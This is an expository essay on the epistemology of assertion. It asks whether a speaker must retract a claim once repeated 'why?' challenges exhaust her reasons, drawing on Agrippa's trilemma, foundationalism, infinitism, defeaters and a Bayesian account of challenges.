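# Must a speaker withdraw or withhold a claim when repeated challenges exhaust the reasons for it?

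## What happens when someone keeps asking a speaker for reasons?

To assert something is to claim that it is true, for example that a shop shuts at six or that a bridge is safe to cross. People use assertions to share information and coordinate what they do, and they ask for reasons when they are unsure whether to rely on one. An answer or two is usually enough. But a person can ask "Why think that?" about every answer, and ancient sceptics argued that a speaker who is asked often enough must end up with nothing acceptable to say. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, still disagree about what that means for the speaker's belief. They also disagree about the separate question of whether she must take back her assertion or stop making it.

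### The last train and the capital of Australia

Ruth tells Paul that the last train leaves at 23:40. Paul asks why she thinks so, and she says it's in the timetable. He asks why she thinks the timetable is right, and she says the operator is reliable, because every one of its trains she has taken has left on time. He asks why she thinks the operator is reliable. Ruth has already told him about her own journeys and has nothing to add.

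Paul has only asked for reasons and has not mentioned a strike or a cancelled service. Ruth still has all the grounds she had when she first spoke.

At the next table Hanna says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. She is right, and she remembers it clearly, but when a friend asks why she thinks so, she has no idea where she learned it. She can say "I just remember", but if the friend asks why her memory for capitals is reliable, she probably has no further reason to give. Ruth could answer two challenges and Hanna barely one, but it would be odd to conclude that Hanna's claim is shakier, since timetables change much more often than capitals do.

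Both women made assertions, because both put a claim forward as true. Ruth could have raised the same claim without asserting it, by guessing ("23:40, at a guess"), asking, or supposing ("If it goes at 23:40, we have time for another"). The difference is easier to recognise than to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some sense, so putting a claim forward as true is not enough to distinguish assertion from them.

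Paul's questions are bare challenges, meaning that he asks for reasons without giving any ground for doubt. If he had said that a notice by the ticket office announces engineering work tonight, he would have made a reasoned challenge, which includes evidence or argument against the claim. (A flat "That's not true" is harder to classify, because it contains no argument but the disagreement may itself be evidence.) Philosophers of argument disagree about how much the difference matters. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, sets out two positions. On the first, a speaker must support or retract any assertion that someone questions. On the second, some assertions need no support until somebody has supported their negation.

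Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, also separates two questions a questioner can ask about a reason, "Why think that's true?" and "Why think that's relevant?" Paul might accept that the timetable lists 23:40 and still ask what a timetable has to do with when a train leaves. Although this question sounds silly, it is harder to end than a question about truth.

### What the speaker can do

Ruth can defend the claim, normally by asserting something else in its support, as she does twice, or by referring the question to her source ("Ask the operator"). Bronner argues that she can also defend a claim without asserting anything else. If a man says his pocket watch is broken and someone asks "Why think that's true?", he can take out the visibly broken watch. He has then given a reason, and because a watch is neither true nor false, nobody can ask him to show that it is true.

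Ruth is in a weaker position. Seeing a train leave at 23:40 with no other after it would settle her claim, but by then Paul would have missed it. She could point to the timetable on the station wall. Bronner holds that pointing to something that clearly makes a claim likely is an adequate defence, so this may count. But Paul can ask why the timetable is relevant, and Bronner concedes that pointing at things does not stop a questioner who keeps asking about relevance. Bronner also limits the proposal to claims that the senses can provide evidence for, which excludes mathematics.

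Ruth can also qualify the claim. By saying "I think it's 23:40" or "It's probably 23:40", she takes on less responsibility than she did with the plain statement. Or she can claim only that the timetable gives 23:40, which she can support by showing Paul the timetable. Either way she partly concedes, because she no longer defends her original claim. But she is still as sure of 23:40 as she was before Paul started questioning her, so by saying "probably" she would mislead him about her confidence.

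Ruth can retract her assertion, which means taking it back. Retracting is weaker than denying. If she says "Forget I said it", she has not told Paul that the train leaves at some other time, and she may still believe that it leaves at 23:40. Retracting also differs from withholding, which means not making an assertion, or not making it again. Ruth could let her remark stand but decline to repeat it.

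Finally, she can refuse to answer, for example by saying "It just does". Refusals that look alike can have very different causes. After Paul's first question, Ruth might refuse because she is bored, even though she could cite the timetable in her bag. After his last, she refuses because she has run out of reasons. *Discursive justification and skepticism* (Gerken 2012) counts an assertion as dogmatic when the speaker can state no reasons for it. By that definition, the bored Ruth is rude but not dogmatic, while Hanna's remark about Canberra comes close to being dogmatic from the moment she makes it. Gerken insists that a dogmatic assertion can still express a warranted belief, meaning one that is epistemically good enough, whether or not the believer can state what makes it so.

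### Four questions that are easy to run together

Somebody who watches Ruth fall silent may feel that something has gone wrong for her. It helps to ask what, because there are at least four candidates:

1. Is Ruth's belief justified?
2. Was her assertion proper when she made it?
3. Must she now defend it or retract it?
4. May she repeat it?

Ordinary vocabulary does little to distinguish these. Bronner notes that to "justify an assertion" can mean to make it warranted for someone to assert something, or to defend an assertion already made. "Justified" is similarly ambiguous when applied to beliefs, since being justified is a state of the believer, while justifying is something she does for somebody else.

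Whether a speaker can defend a claim when challenged is a separate question from whether she was entitled to make it. Suppose Ruth had no idea about the train, said "23:40" without hedging because it sounded right, and looked it up only when Paul asked. She can now defend her claim, but she should not have made it. Now suppose that she had checked the timetable beforehand and that Paul really has seen the engineering notice. Her belief was justified and her assertion was proper when she made it, but she now has to deal with the notice or take the claim back. A justified belief does not guarantee a proper assertion either. For example, someone who knows a secret may do wrong by telling it.

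According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Rescorla holds that no rule governs the making of an assertion. Rules apply only afterwards, when a challenge obliges the speaker to defend the claim or retract it. On this view, Ruth's silence affects what she must do now, but it could not show that she broke a rule of assertion when she first spoke.

Whether Ruth may repeat her claim might depend on whom she is talking to and what they want to know. Suppose a stranger asks her when the last train goes while Paul is still waiting for his answer. It would be strange to forbid her to say "23:40" to the stranger just because Paul keeps asking for reasons. Repeating "23:40" to Paul, however, wouldn't answer him, because he already has the claim and is asking for a reason.

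### The three modes in Sextus Empiricus

The argument that Ruth was always going to run out of reasons comes down to us in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus's handbook of Greek scepticism from around AD 200. Sextus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, for bringing people to suspend judgement, and credits them to "the later Sceptics". The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius attributes them to Agrippa and his school, as Zalabardo (2006) mentions in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*. The three modes that matter most here are therefore now called Agrippa's trilemma.

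In the mode of infinite regress, the sceptic says that any proof a person offers needs a further proof, which needs another, so the argument never has a starting point. In the mode of circularity, the proof offered for a claim depends on the claim itself. In the mode of hypothesis, a person who has been repeatedly pressed for further proof assumes something without proving it and argues from there.

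Sextus applies them to disputes about what people perceive. If someone tries to settle such a dispute with another perception, that perception needs confirming too, and so on without end. If she turns to reasoning instead, she finds that people dispute that as well. Supporting the reasoning with more reasoning restarts the regress, and supporting it with perception makes the argument circular. She might then try to escape by assuming what she needs.

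Sextus has several replies to that escape, and they fit Ruth's case closely. If her say-so can establish that the operator is reliable, Paul's can establish that it isn't. Assuming something without proof makes it suspect even if it is true, and if it is false, everything she built on it is unsound. If assumption can prove anything, Ruth had no need to cite the operator, because she could have assumed at the outset that the train leaves at 23:40. Sextus argues that if that would have been absurd, it is just as absurd to assume what her claim about the departure time depends on.

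The reply about Paul's say-so is the strongest of these, but it has a weak point. According to this reply, Ruth's assumption and Paul's counter-assumption are equal because neither speaker has offered an argument. They are equal in the conversation, but whether they are equal in every respect depends on whether a belief can be supported by anything besides the arguments its holder can give. Ruth's experience of riding those trains might be such support.

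Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, points out that the three modes of regress, hypothesis and circularity can each bring about suspension of judgement only with the help of the other two. A speaker who faces only the charge of regress can stop giving reasons or return to something she said earlier. If the sceptic may object only to bare assumptions, the speaker can always give one more reason, and she can answer a charge of circularity in the same way.

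In *Agrippa's trilemma*, Burns (2020) follows the historian of philosophy Jonathan Barnes in presenting the combined method almost as a procedure. The challenger asks why the speaker believes the claim. If she has no reason, the challenger accuses her of assuming it. If she gives a reason that has already come up, the challenger accuses her of arguing in a circle. If the reason is new, the challenger asks the same question about that reason. Paul could follow these steps without knowing anything about trains.

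The two remaining modes are discrepancy (people disagree, and nobody has been able to settle the matter) and relativity (how a thing appears depends on who is judging it and in what circumstances). On the philosopher Robert Fogelin's reading, which Lammenranta (2017) discusses in *Neo-Pyrrhonism*, these modes trigger the demand for reasons by showing that there are competing claims, and the trilemma then shows that nobody can meet the demand. If Fogelin is right, Sextus's challenges came with a ground for doubt, namely that other people think otherwise. Barnes treats the disagreement as a psychological aid that the sceptic could do without, since one can ask for grounds whether or not anybody dissents. Machuca agrees that the trilemma can work without disagreement, but denies that disagreement is only a psychological aid, partly because quite a few epistemologists think it illegitimate to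 demand grounds without a concrete reason for doubt. Paul has not pointed to any disagreement, which makes his questions easier to ask but gives Ruth a better case for ignoring them.

Machuca and Burns both read the modes as a strategy against opponents who already accept that circular arguments, endless regresses and bare assumptions are bad ways of supporting a claim. Sextus was not trying to prove a theory, and he need not accept those standards himself. An opponent who saw nothing wrong with bare assumptions would feel no pressure to suspend judgement.

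### Williams's version, step by step

Most recent discussions start from a restatement by the epistemologist Michael Williams, in his book *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), which Gerken quotes at length. Williams turns the trilemma into a conversation. Suppose I make a claim, Williams writes; you may ask whether I know it or am just assuming it. If I say that I know it, you may ask how, and I have to cite something in support. Then you may ask the same about what I cited, because an assumption would be no basis for knowledge. Under constant questioning I can keep trying to think of something new to say, or at some point refuse to answer, or repeat something I said earlier. "None of these gives us what we want." (Williams states the problem in order to resist it, and denies that the questioner is always entitled to go on asking.)

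Spelled out as premises, with the claim that it needs but leaves unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. A speaker who asserts something claims, at least by implication, to know it.
2. If someone asks how she knows it, she must cite a reason.
3. That reason is a further claim, and the same question applies to it.
4. So if the questioner never stops, she must produce new reasons for ever, repeat a reason she has already given, or stop at a claim for which she gives no reason.
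5. None of these defends what she originally asserted.
6. So she cannot defend it to a tireless questioner.
7. **If she cannot defend it to a tireless questioner, she does not know it.**
8. So she does not know it.

Since the assertion could have been anything, the conclusion covers everything anybody has ever asserted.

Bronner's broken watch is a counterexample to line 3, at least until the questioner asks about relevance. Lines 2 and 3 also assume that every request for a reason is legitimate. But the argument changes subject at the line in bold. Up to line 6 it concerns what a speaker can accomplish in a conversation with someone who keeps asking for reasons, and from line 7 on it concerns what she knows. Sextus makes the same change in a passage that Bronner quotes. He argues that a proof needs a proof and so on for ever, that nobody can prove infinitely many things, and that "therefore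 it is impossible to know that some things are true".

Line 7 is also stronger than it looks. If it is true, Ruth did not know when the last train left even before Paul spoke, because he could have asked, so she did not lose that knowledge by running out of reasons. Having twenty reasons ready instead of two would not have helped her. The same is true of Hanna and the operator's own timetable planner. This argument therefore cannot explain why people feel that some speakers run out of reasons too soon and others don't, because it implies that everyone does.

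Lammenranta argues for a principle close to line 7, that if someone is justified in believing something, she can defend it against appropriate challenges. The argument rests on the idea that people say someone knows something in order to pick her out as an informant. If Paul doubts what Ruth tells him, it is appropriate for him to ask how she knows. If she cannot give him reasons that he accepts, he will not use her as an informant, and he will deny that she knows. Ruth will want to convince him, and if she can't, she may take back her claim to know.

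This shows that the ability to answer matters to people who are deciding whom to trust, but not that a speaker must be able to satisfy someone who never stops asking. Lammenranta grants that people ordinarily credit someone with knowledge while knowing that there are others whom that person could never convince. The stranger with the suitcase does this when he thanks Ruth and walks to the platform.

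On the other side, Gerken argues that wanting knowledge differs from wanting to be able to argue for it against a doubter, and that a premise tying the two together "seems hard to justify". Zalabardo similarly argues that even if every attempt to defend a belief against a persistent sceptic ends in one of the three ways, someone still has to explain how this harms the believer's position. Melchior (2021), in *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement*, thinks the trilemma is unsound as a measure of how much anyone knows, but that it reveals something about the limits of persuasive argument. That seems the fairest reading of lines 1 to 6, where Ruth cannot persuade someone who grants her nothing.

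### The version without a questioner

A sceptic can avoid line 7 by giving an argument in which nobody asks for reasons. Zalabardo reconstructs such an argument from three assumptions. A belief has warrant only if the believer has adequate evidence for it; adequate evidence consists of other warranted beliefs that she takes to make that belief likely; and warrant cannot come from a circle. If we trace the evidence for any belief backwards, every line of support will continue forever through new beliefs, return to a belief already on it, or end in a belief without warrant. People have finitely many beliefs, so no line can continue forever in this way. It follows that no belief has warrant.

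The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism presents the three best-known theories of justification as replies to this problem. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs are built on those. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its place in a system of beliefs that support one another. Infinitists hold that a belief is fully justified only if an endless series of non-repeating reasons supports it.

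A theory that answers this argument may still not help Ruth in the bar. Peter Klein, the leading infinitist, illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue, retold by Lammenranta, between Fred the Foundationalist and Doris the Doubter. Fred defends a claim with one reason after another until he reaches a proposition he regards as basic, which he says needs no reason. Doris grants that basic propositions have some special feature that makes them basic, but asks whether propositions with that feature are likely to be true. If Fred says yes, she asks for his reasons and the questioning resumes. If he says no, or that he has no view, he has undermined his original claim.

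Fred can answer yes, and even give reasons for that answer, while insisting that his basic belief never depended on those reasons. On his view, they explain why the belief is justified, and plenty of people have justified beliefs without being able to explain why they are justified. Doris will complain that he has changed the subject, since she wanted a reason to think the proposition true. Lammenranta concludes that foundationalists cannot stop the exchange of reasons, but that this does not show that Fred's beliefs are unjustified. Klein thinks infinitists do better here, because only they can raise the standing of a questioned claim without dogmatism. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, replies that a foundationalist can do this equally well.

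So a person can reject line 7, hold a respectable theory of how beliefs come to be justified, and still be unable to answer Doris. Lammenranta describes a diagnosis of the trilemma, found in Rescorla and Gerken, that accepts this result. Perhaps a proper assertion requires the speaker to meet challenges but knowledge does not, and the trilemma seems to threaten knowledge only because people confuse the two. The argument would then cast doubt on Ruth's right to tell Paul about the timetable, but not on her knowledge of it. Sextus gives this some support when he says that "it is impossible to make an assertion" about disputes that nobody can decide. Duncan Pritchard, whom Lammenranta also cites, goes further. On his reading, the ancient sceptics themselves could have beliefs, and even knowledge, like anyone else, so long as they made no dogmatic assertions.

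## Can a belief be justified if its holder cannot say why?

The trilemma threatens knowledge only if we accept line 7, the claim that a speaker does not know what she asserts if she cannot defend it to a tireless questioner. Most epistemologists reject that claim, and many of them rely on a distinction that the American philosopher William Alston thought his colleagues kept overlooking.

### The state and the activity

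Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, distinguishes being justified in a belief from justifying it. He might be justified in believing that there is milk on the table because he sees it there, even though he has done nothing to show this to anyone, and most perceptual knowledge is like this.

The milk example alone does not refute line 7, which concerns what a speaker is able to do, because Alston could at least say "I can see it". To reject line 7, he needs the stronger claim that a person can be justified even when she is incapable of justifying her belief. He makes that claim too, as does Robert Audi, who compares the believer to a little child who has a good character but could not defend it against attack.

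Howard-Snyder (2012) argues for the stronger claim in *Foundationalism*, partly by example. Young children have many justified beliefs but lack the skill and the concepts to argue for them, and shyness, anger or shock can leave a competent adult unable to produce an argument. The adults are weak evidence because they still have the ability to argue and temporarily can't use it. The children are better evidence if "justified" means the same for them as for adults, which some philosophers deny.

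The distinction doesn't help against Zalabardo's version of the regress, because nobody in that version asks for reasons. Its weak point is the assumption that only other warranted beliefs can give a belief warrant. In *Two Types of Foundationalism* (1976), Alston allows that a line of support might end in a belief justified by something other than its relation to further justified beliefs, a possibility Zalabardo's sceptic leaves out.

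Alston adds that a person can be justified in believing something without being justified in believing *that she is justified*. The second belief always needs support from other beliefs, because she must have grounds for thinking that her original belief has some feature and that beliefs with this feature are justified. This supports Fred the Foundationalist's answer to Doris, because the reasons Doris kept demanding were reasons for a belief about justification.

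### Pryor on seeing a hand

What could justify a belief, if not another belief? Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, gives an answer for perception, which he calls dogmatism. (It is a theory about where justification comes from, and has nothing to do with refusing to give reasons.)

On Pryor's view, an experience represents the world as being some way, for example as containing a hand. He holds that someone who has such an experience thereby has justification for believing that there is a hand. This justification is *immediate*, meaning that it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else, including claims about what her experiences are like or how reliable her eyes are.

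Immediate justification need not be strong, and it is only *prima facie*, so a defeater can remove it. Evidence that a person's eyes are malfunctioning, or that the hand she seems to see is not there, would be a defeater. Without such evidence, she is justified. Pryor also limits immediate perceptual justification to what experience represents most directly. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" and concludes that the tank is empty relies on what she knows about gauges, so her justification is not immediate. But if it looks to her as if there is a light ahead, she can be immediately justified in believing that there is one.

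Pryor uses this against a sceptic who suggests that an evil demon might be producing all our experiences. Put in terms of justification, the argument goes:

1. Any justification you have for believing that no demon is deceiving you rests partly on what you perceive.
2. Before perception can justify you in believing anything about the world, you need justification for believing that no demon is deceiving you, and it must not rest on the perceptual beliefs in question.
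3. So perception cannot justify you in believing anything about the world.

"Before" refers to the order of support, not time. Pryor grants the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. If the experience of a hand immediately justifies the belief that there is a hand, a person doesn't have to rule out the demon first. She would have to do so only if she acquired evidence of one.

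Pryor wants to explain how people who are not already sceptics can keep their ordinary view of perception. His account won't convert sceptics, and he doesn't expect it to. His model is G. E. Moore, who held up his hands as proof of an external world and said that he knew his premises although he could not prove them. Pryor agrees that a person can reasonably hold beliefs for which she has no argument that avoids begging the question. He argues for this only for justification, but says he believes the account extends to knowledge.

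Pryor's case for the view is modest. He says that it is intuitively natural and argues that the usual objections to it fail. Lyons (2020), in *Two dogmas of empirical justification*, doubts that it is so natural. He imagines Mary, who sees red for the first time with nothing around her to indicate which colour it is. She has no idea that the thing in front of her is red, so her experience does not seem to justify her in believing that it is. Pryor could reply that Mary's experience does not yet represent the thing *as red*, since he allows that training can change what a person's experiences represent. He would then need to explain what her experience lacks. Lyons accepts that perception gives people justified beliefs, but he doubts that experiences are what justify them. If he is right, perceivers are even less able to say what justifies their beliefs than Pryor supposed.

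### Entitlement and forgotten evidence

Dogmatism about perception applies to the belief about the light ahead, but not to Hanna's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. That belief doesn't rest on anything she is now perceiving, and she has no idea where she learned it.

Burge (2020), in *Entitlement*, uses the broader category of warrant, which he divides into *justification*, or warrant through reason, and *entitlement*, or warrant without reason. His "justification" is therefore narrower than Alston's or Pryor's. His main example of entitlement is perceptual belief, which he thinks philosophers have described far too intellectually. On his account, a warranted belief requires a competence that non-accidentally connects beliefs of that type with the facts. Pryor, by contrast, believes that experience would justify our beliefs however unreliable it was.

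Burge also says that a person can be warranted in relying on her memory. If so, Hanna may be warranted in believing that Australia's capital is Canberra even though she has forgotten the evidence that first persuaded her.

In epistemology, the problem of forgotten evidence is whether a belief can stay justified after its holder has forgotten the evidence for it. Alvin Goldman gives a well-known example in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally once read in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for you. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has no other evidence. In a second version, Sally got the belief from a disreputable tabloid and has forgotten that too. If questioned, she would give the same answers in both versions, but Goldman thinks her belief is justified only in the first. If he is right, whether a belief is justified can depend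 on a history the believer cannot report.

Goldman argues against internalism, which here means the view that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of by reflection. Externalists deny this. An internalist can reply that Sally has replaced her old reason with a new one, namely that she seems to remember the fact and her memory is usually good. This is plausible, but it applies to both Sallys, so the internalist has to say that they are now equally justified. That seems acceptable if we are asking what Sally ought to believe *now*, but much less so if we are asking whether her belief was well founded. It makes little difference to Hanna which side is right, because either she has warrant that she can't state or she already states it by saying "I just remember".

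### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour, then a critic of foundationalism, published the most famous counterexample to externalism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). In it, a man named Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under normal conditions, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this either.

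BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is not justified. He argues that, from Norman's own point of view, it is an accident that the belief is true, and that Norman is irrational to hold it. Internalists take the case to show that a belief from a reliable source is justified only if the believer also has some reason to think it true.

An externalist can reply that Norman is justified after all, and that he seems irrational only because we imagine ourselves in his place and know how poor the record of clairvoyants is. Goldman instead agreed with BonJour that Norman is not justified. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he suggested that Norman ought to reason that if he had such a power, he would surely have found some sign of it by now, and that this undermines his belief. Other externalists require more than reliability, for example that the belief come from faculties that are working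 as they should. They can then say that Hanna's memory meets this condition but Norman's strange power does not.

The strong intuition about Norman counts against the simplest theory, on which reliability alone makes a belief justified. But it doesn't support line 7, because Norman has no reason at all, rather than a reason he cannot put into words. BonJour himself did not require people to be able to state their reasons. Leite (2004) points out in *On Justifying and Being Justified* that BonJour's theory at the time allowed a belief to be justified even if its holder was too stupid to make the justification explicit.

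### Leite's case for being able to justify

Adam Leite holds that a belief is justified only if its holder can say why. He thinks Alston, BonJour and most of their contemporaries share a mistaken picture, which he calls the Spectatorial Conception. On that picture, facts already in place determine whether a belief is justified, and a person who justifies her belief only reports those facts.

Leite starts from a point his opponents accept, that someone can have excellent evidence and still believe for a bad reason, such as wishful thinking. Her belief is then unjustified. So a theory of justified belief has to explain what it is to base a belief on one reason rather than another. The usual answer is that the basis is whatever caused the belief or sustains it. On this view, a person has to discover her own reasons much as she would discover somebody else's.

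But people don't treat their own reasons as hidden causes to be investigated. When Paul asks Ruth why she thinks the operator is reliable, she thinks about trains, not her psychology. If she answered, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these", Paul could fairly tell her to make up her mind. If a stated reason turned out to be worthless, a speaker who had only been reporting hidden causes could say that he may have misidentified his reasons, so his belief may still be justified. Leite thinks this excuse is unacceptable because, by sincerely offering the reason, the speaker committed himself to finding a better one or giving up the belief if it failed.

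Leite concludes that holding a belief for a reason involves a commitment. A person with this commitment must be able to show it in what she says and does, unless something like exhaustion, amnesia or repression prevents her. So if good reasons justify her belief because she holds it *for* those reasons, she must be able to give them.

Leite also extends the requirement to beliefs held for no particular reason, such as his own belief that he lives in the United States. Many of his other beliefs support it, but none of them is *the* basis for it. In his finished account, an adult is justified in a belief if she can use what she already believes to give objectively good reasons for it and answer certain objections, and if she does not hold it for bad reasons.

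This is less demanding than it sounds. A mechanic who can't explain himself can give a reason by tapping the fuel pump and saying "Listen to that". Leite accepts that "I see that it is so", or even "There is no reason to doubt it", can be an adequate reason in the right setting. He also insists that what matters is the quality of the reasons, not whether they satisfy the listener, who may be stubborn or confused. Ruth probably meets these standards, and Hanna may too. So even Leite, the best-known defender of a tie between being justified and being able to justify, would not accept line 7, because he doesn't let a tireless questioner decide whether a belief is justified.

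Leite says that young children and animals are neither justified nor unjustified in his sense. His eighteen-month-old son believed that the aeroplanes overhead were geese, and nobody would say that the boy was obliged to produce better evidence or drop the belief. Leite doesn't mind if people call a toddler's or a dog's belief "justified" when it responds to good evidence, so long as they don't assume that an adult's justification is the same thing. This answers Howard-Snyder's example of children, but it also makes the dispute partly about which status should be called "justified".

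The regress is harder to answer. If Ruth must be able to justify her belief by citing something she is also justified in believing, she must be able to justify that too, and so on. Leite replies that she needs to be able to justify each of her beliefs, but not all of them at once. In *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification*, he adds a way to continue when she has no further supporting beliefs. As Perrine explains in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, she can say that there is no reason to doubt the claim, then that there is no reason to doubt *that*, and so on as long as necessary. Perrine argues that this does not escape a vicious regress, and it is hard to see how the tenth step supports anything that the first did not.

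Leite is persuasive about people who offer reasons. If someone defends a belief with a bad argument and, when it fails, says that he must have had some better reason all along, he is not entitled to be taken seriously. But this may show only what he is obliged to do once he has given the argument, not whether his belief was justified beforehand. Leite offers much less support for extending the point to every justified belief. His main argument is to ask why anyone who accepts a general link between being justified and being able to justify would not require that ability in each case. Perception and memory give a good answer to that question. An argument about basing also leaves Pryor's claim mostly unaffected, because Pryor asks only what a person has good reason to believe and deliberately sets aside what she bases her belief on.

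### Must the reasons go on forever?

Peter Klein, the infinitist, has a different objection to Pryor's kind of stopping point. He thinks a reason with no further reason behind it is arbitrary. Howard-Snyder and Coffman set out his argument in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*. If foundationalism is true, some beliefs are justified even though no further reason makes it even slightly better to hold them than to hold a contrary belief. Klein argues that there can be no such beliefs, so foundationalism is false.

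The argument depends on what counts as a reason. If only beliefs count, a foundationalist accepts that some justified beliefs have no further reasons behind them, but it doesn't follow that they are arbitrary. Someone who seems to see a light ahead has an experience that favours believing there is a light over believing there is none. If experiences count as reasons too, the foundationalist can deny the first premise. Sextus could not match Ruth's experience of a light just by saying the opposite, as he could with a bare assumption.

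Klein's other argument, which underlies his dialogue between Fred and Doris, is that only an infinitist can make a questioned claim more credible by reasoning. Sextus complains that an endless series of reasons has no starting point, and Klein answers that reasoning starts from doubt. Each new reason moves the speaker further from the questioned claim and makes the claim more credible. The series is never complete, so the matter is never completely settled, but Klein thinks the claim can still become credible enough for knowledge.

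Turri uses this answer against Klein. Suppose Fran, a foundationalist, says that the tree by the ninth green is an elm. When a doubter questions her, she cites its leaves, then their shape and texture, and eventually a belief she regards as basic. By then she has lengthened her series of reasons, which by Klein's own standard makes her claim more credible. Klein can't object that her series will end, because the need for an endless series is what he is trying to prove. Fran doesn't have to be dogmatic either, since she can agree that the matter is never completely settled.

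Turri also shows that a foundationalist can have an endless supply of reasons. Suppose Fran sees that it is 2:05 and says that it is past 2:00. If asked why, she can answer that it is past 2:04. If challenged again, she can answer that it is past 2:04:30, then that it is past 2:04:45, and so on, halving the remaining time to 2:05 with each answer. Every reason is new and there is no last one, but they are all justified because she can see what time it is.

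Turri grants Klein's standard only for the sake of argument, and his reply succeeds. The clock example suggests a stronger conclusion than he draws. Nobody who doubted that Fran could tell the time would be reassured if her twentieth reason cited another fraction of a minute. If an endless series of reasons can add so little, the length of a series isn't what makes a claim credible. Howard-Snyder thinks Klein goes wrong earlier, by treating foundationalism as a theory of how people should give reasons when it is a theory of how justified beliefs depend on one another. This is Alston's distinction again, and it seems right here.

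### Believing something and telling someone

So a belief can be justified even if its holder can't say why. Alston's distinction implies that Hanna may keep believing that the capital is Canberra, but not that she may tell people so and ignore anyone who asks how she knows. One of his own arguments helps to explain why.

Bruce Aune objected to foundationalism on the grounds that clear-headed people never accept a claim merely because someone makes it. They consider whether the observer was reliable, whether the light was good and so on. In *Two Types of Foundationalism*, Alston replies that Aune has described the listener's position. Suppose Ruth looks out of the window and says that it is raining, while Paul has his back to the glass. Ruth can be immediately justified in believing it. Paul can't, because he is relying on Ruth's word and needs some justification for thinking that she is in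 a position to know.

When Ruth asserts that it is raining, she invites Paul to rely on her, but he can't see what she sees through the window. A rule of assertion might therefore require her to have something to offer him that she didn't need for her own belief. Leite similarly holds that we may rely on a dog as we rely on an instrument, but that a dog can't be entitled to tell us how things are and invite us to take its word for it. If he is right, speaking on one's own authority takes abilities that a reliable source of information may lack.

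A philosopher could therefore agree with Alston about belief and still hold that a speaker who can give no reasons for a belief should not assert it. She could also agree with Leite about belief and let people assert things freely until somebody objects. To choose between these positions, we need to know what a listener learns when a speaker has no more reasons to give, and what the speaker committed to by making the assertion.

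## Is a challenge, or a failure to answer it, evidence of error?

When Ruth runs out of reasons for her claim about the 23:40 train, Paul may start to doubt that she knows when it leaves. If he is right to doubt it, perhaps she should too. The questioning would then be evidence against her claim, and by the end she would no longer be justified in believing it. This would explain how a proper assertion could become improper. Some questioning does work this way, depending on who is asking and what the claim is about.

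### Ways to lose a justification

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes several kinds of defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a justification. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the grounds for the belief, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent tells him that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but he can't tell by looking.

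Paul could give Ruth a defeater of either kind. If a guard has told him that the last train goes at 23:10, he can rebut her claim. If he notices that her timetable is last year's, he can undercut her claim, even though this year's last train may well leave at the same time. A defeater can also be partial. If Paul looks as though he might be teasing her, Ruth should become less confident but keep her belief.

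*Higher-order* defeaters concern the believer herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* retells a standard example in which a pilot works out that he can reach Hawaii, then remembers that he is suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia often harms pilots' reasoning without their noticing, so that they reach the right conclusion only half the time. The pilot has learned nothing new about his fuel or the distance. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) contrasts such evidence with an updated weather forecast, which may require someone to change her mind about tomorrow's sunshine but doesn't suggest that she reasoned badly.

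"Why think that?" doesn't state a defeater of any of these kinds, but the fact that somebody asked may still be evidence of error. If a listener who normally believes what people tell him challenges Ruth on this particular claim, he may have noticed something wrong with it.

Some philosophers think a speaker can lose her justification even if the questioning is no evidence of error. Suppose Paul's questions rattle Ruth, and she comes to think, for no good reason, that her grounds are poor. Michael Bergmann holds that a person has a defeater whenever she consciously takes her belief to be defeated, however bad her reasons. Alston disagreed because he thought only a belief with some warrant of its own can defeat a warranted one. Bergmann grants that when two beliefs conflict, it may still be more reasonable to give up the less warranted one, so even on his view Ruth might do better to give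 up her doubt than to take back her claim.

### How far a challenge should lower confidence

Suppose a speaker is 90% confident of something she has said, and her listeners challenge her twice as often when she is wrong as when she is right. One of them challenges her. We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to work out how confident she should now be. It is simplest in terms of odds:

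new odds = old odds × (chance of a challenge if she is right ÷ chance of a challenge if she is wrong)

At 90%, the odds that she is right are 9 to 1. The challenge halves them to 4.5 to 1, which is about 82%. She should be a little less sure, but she doesn't need to retract.

If a second listener of the same kind challenges her independently, her confidence should fall to 69%. A third challenge should bring it to 53%, a fourth to 36% and a fifth to 22%. She should now think that she is probably wrong, although nobody has given her a reason. This depends heavily on whether the challengers are independent. If four of them spoke up only because the first one did, she should treat all five challenges as little more than one.

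If a questioner challenges everything equally, he is just as likely to challenge Ruth when she is right as when she is wrong, so she should stay at 90% however often he repeats himself. Paul seems to be this kind of questioner, and his persistence even gives Ruth a reason to discount his first question. When he asked why she thought the train left at 23:40, she might have wondered whether he had heard something. Now that he has asked the same thing about the timetable and the operator, it seems more likely that he would have asked whatever she had said.

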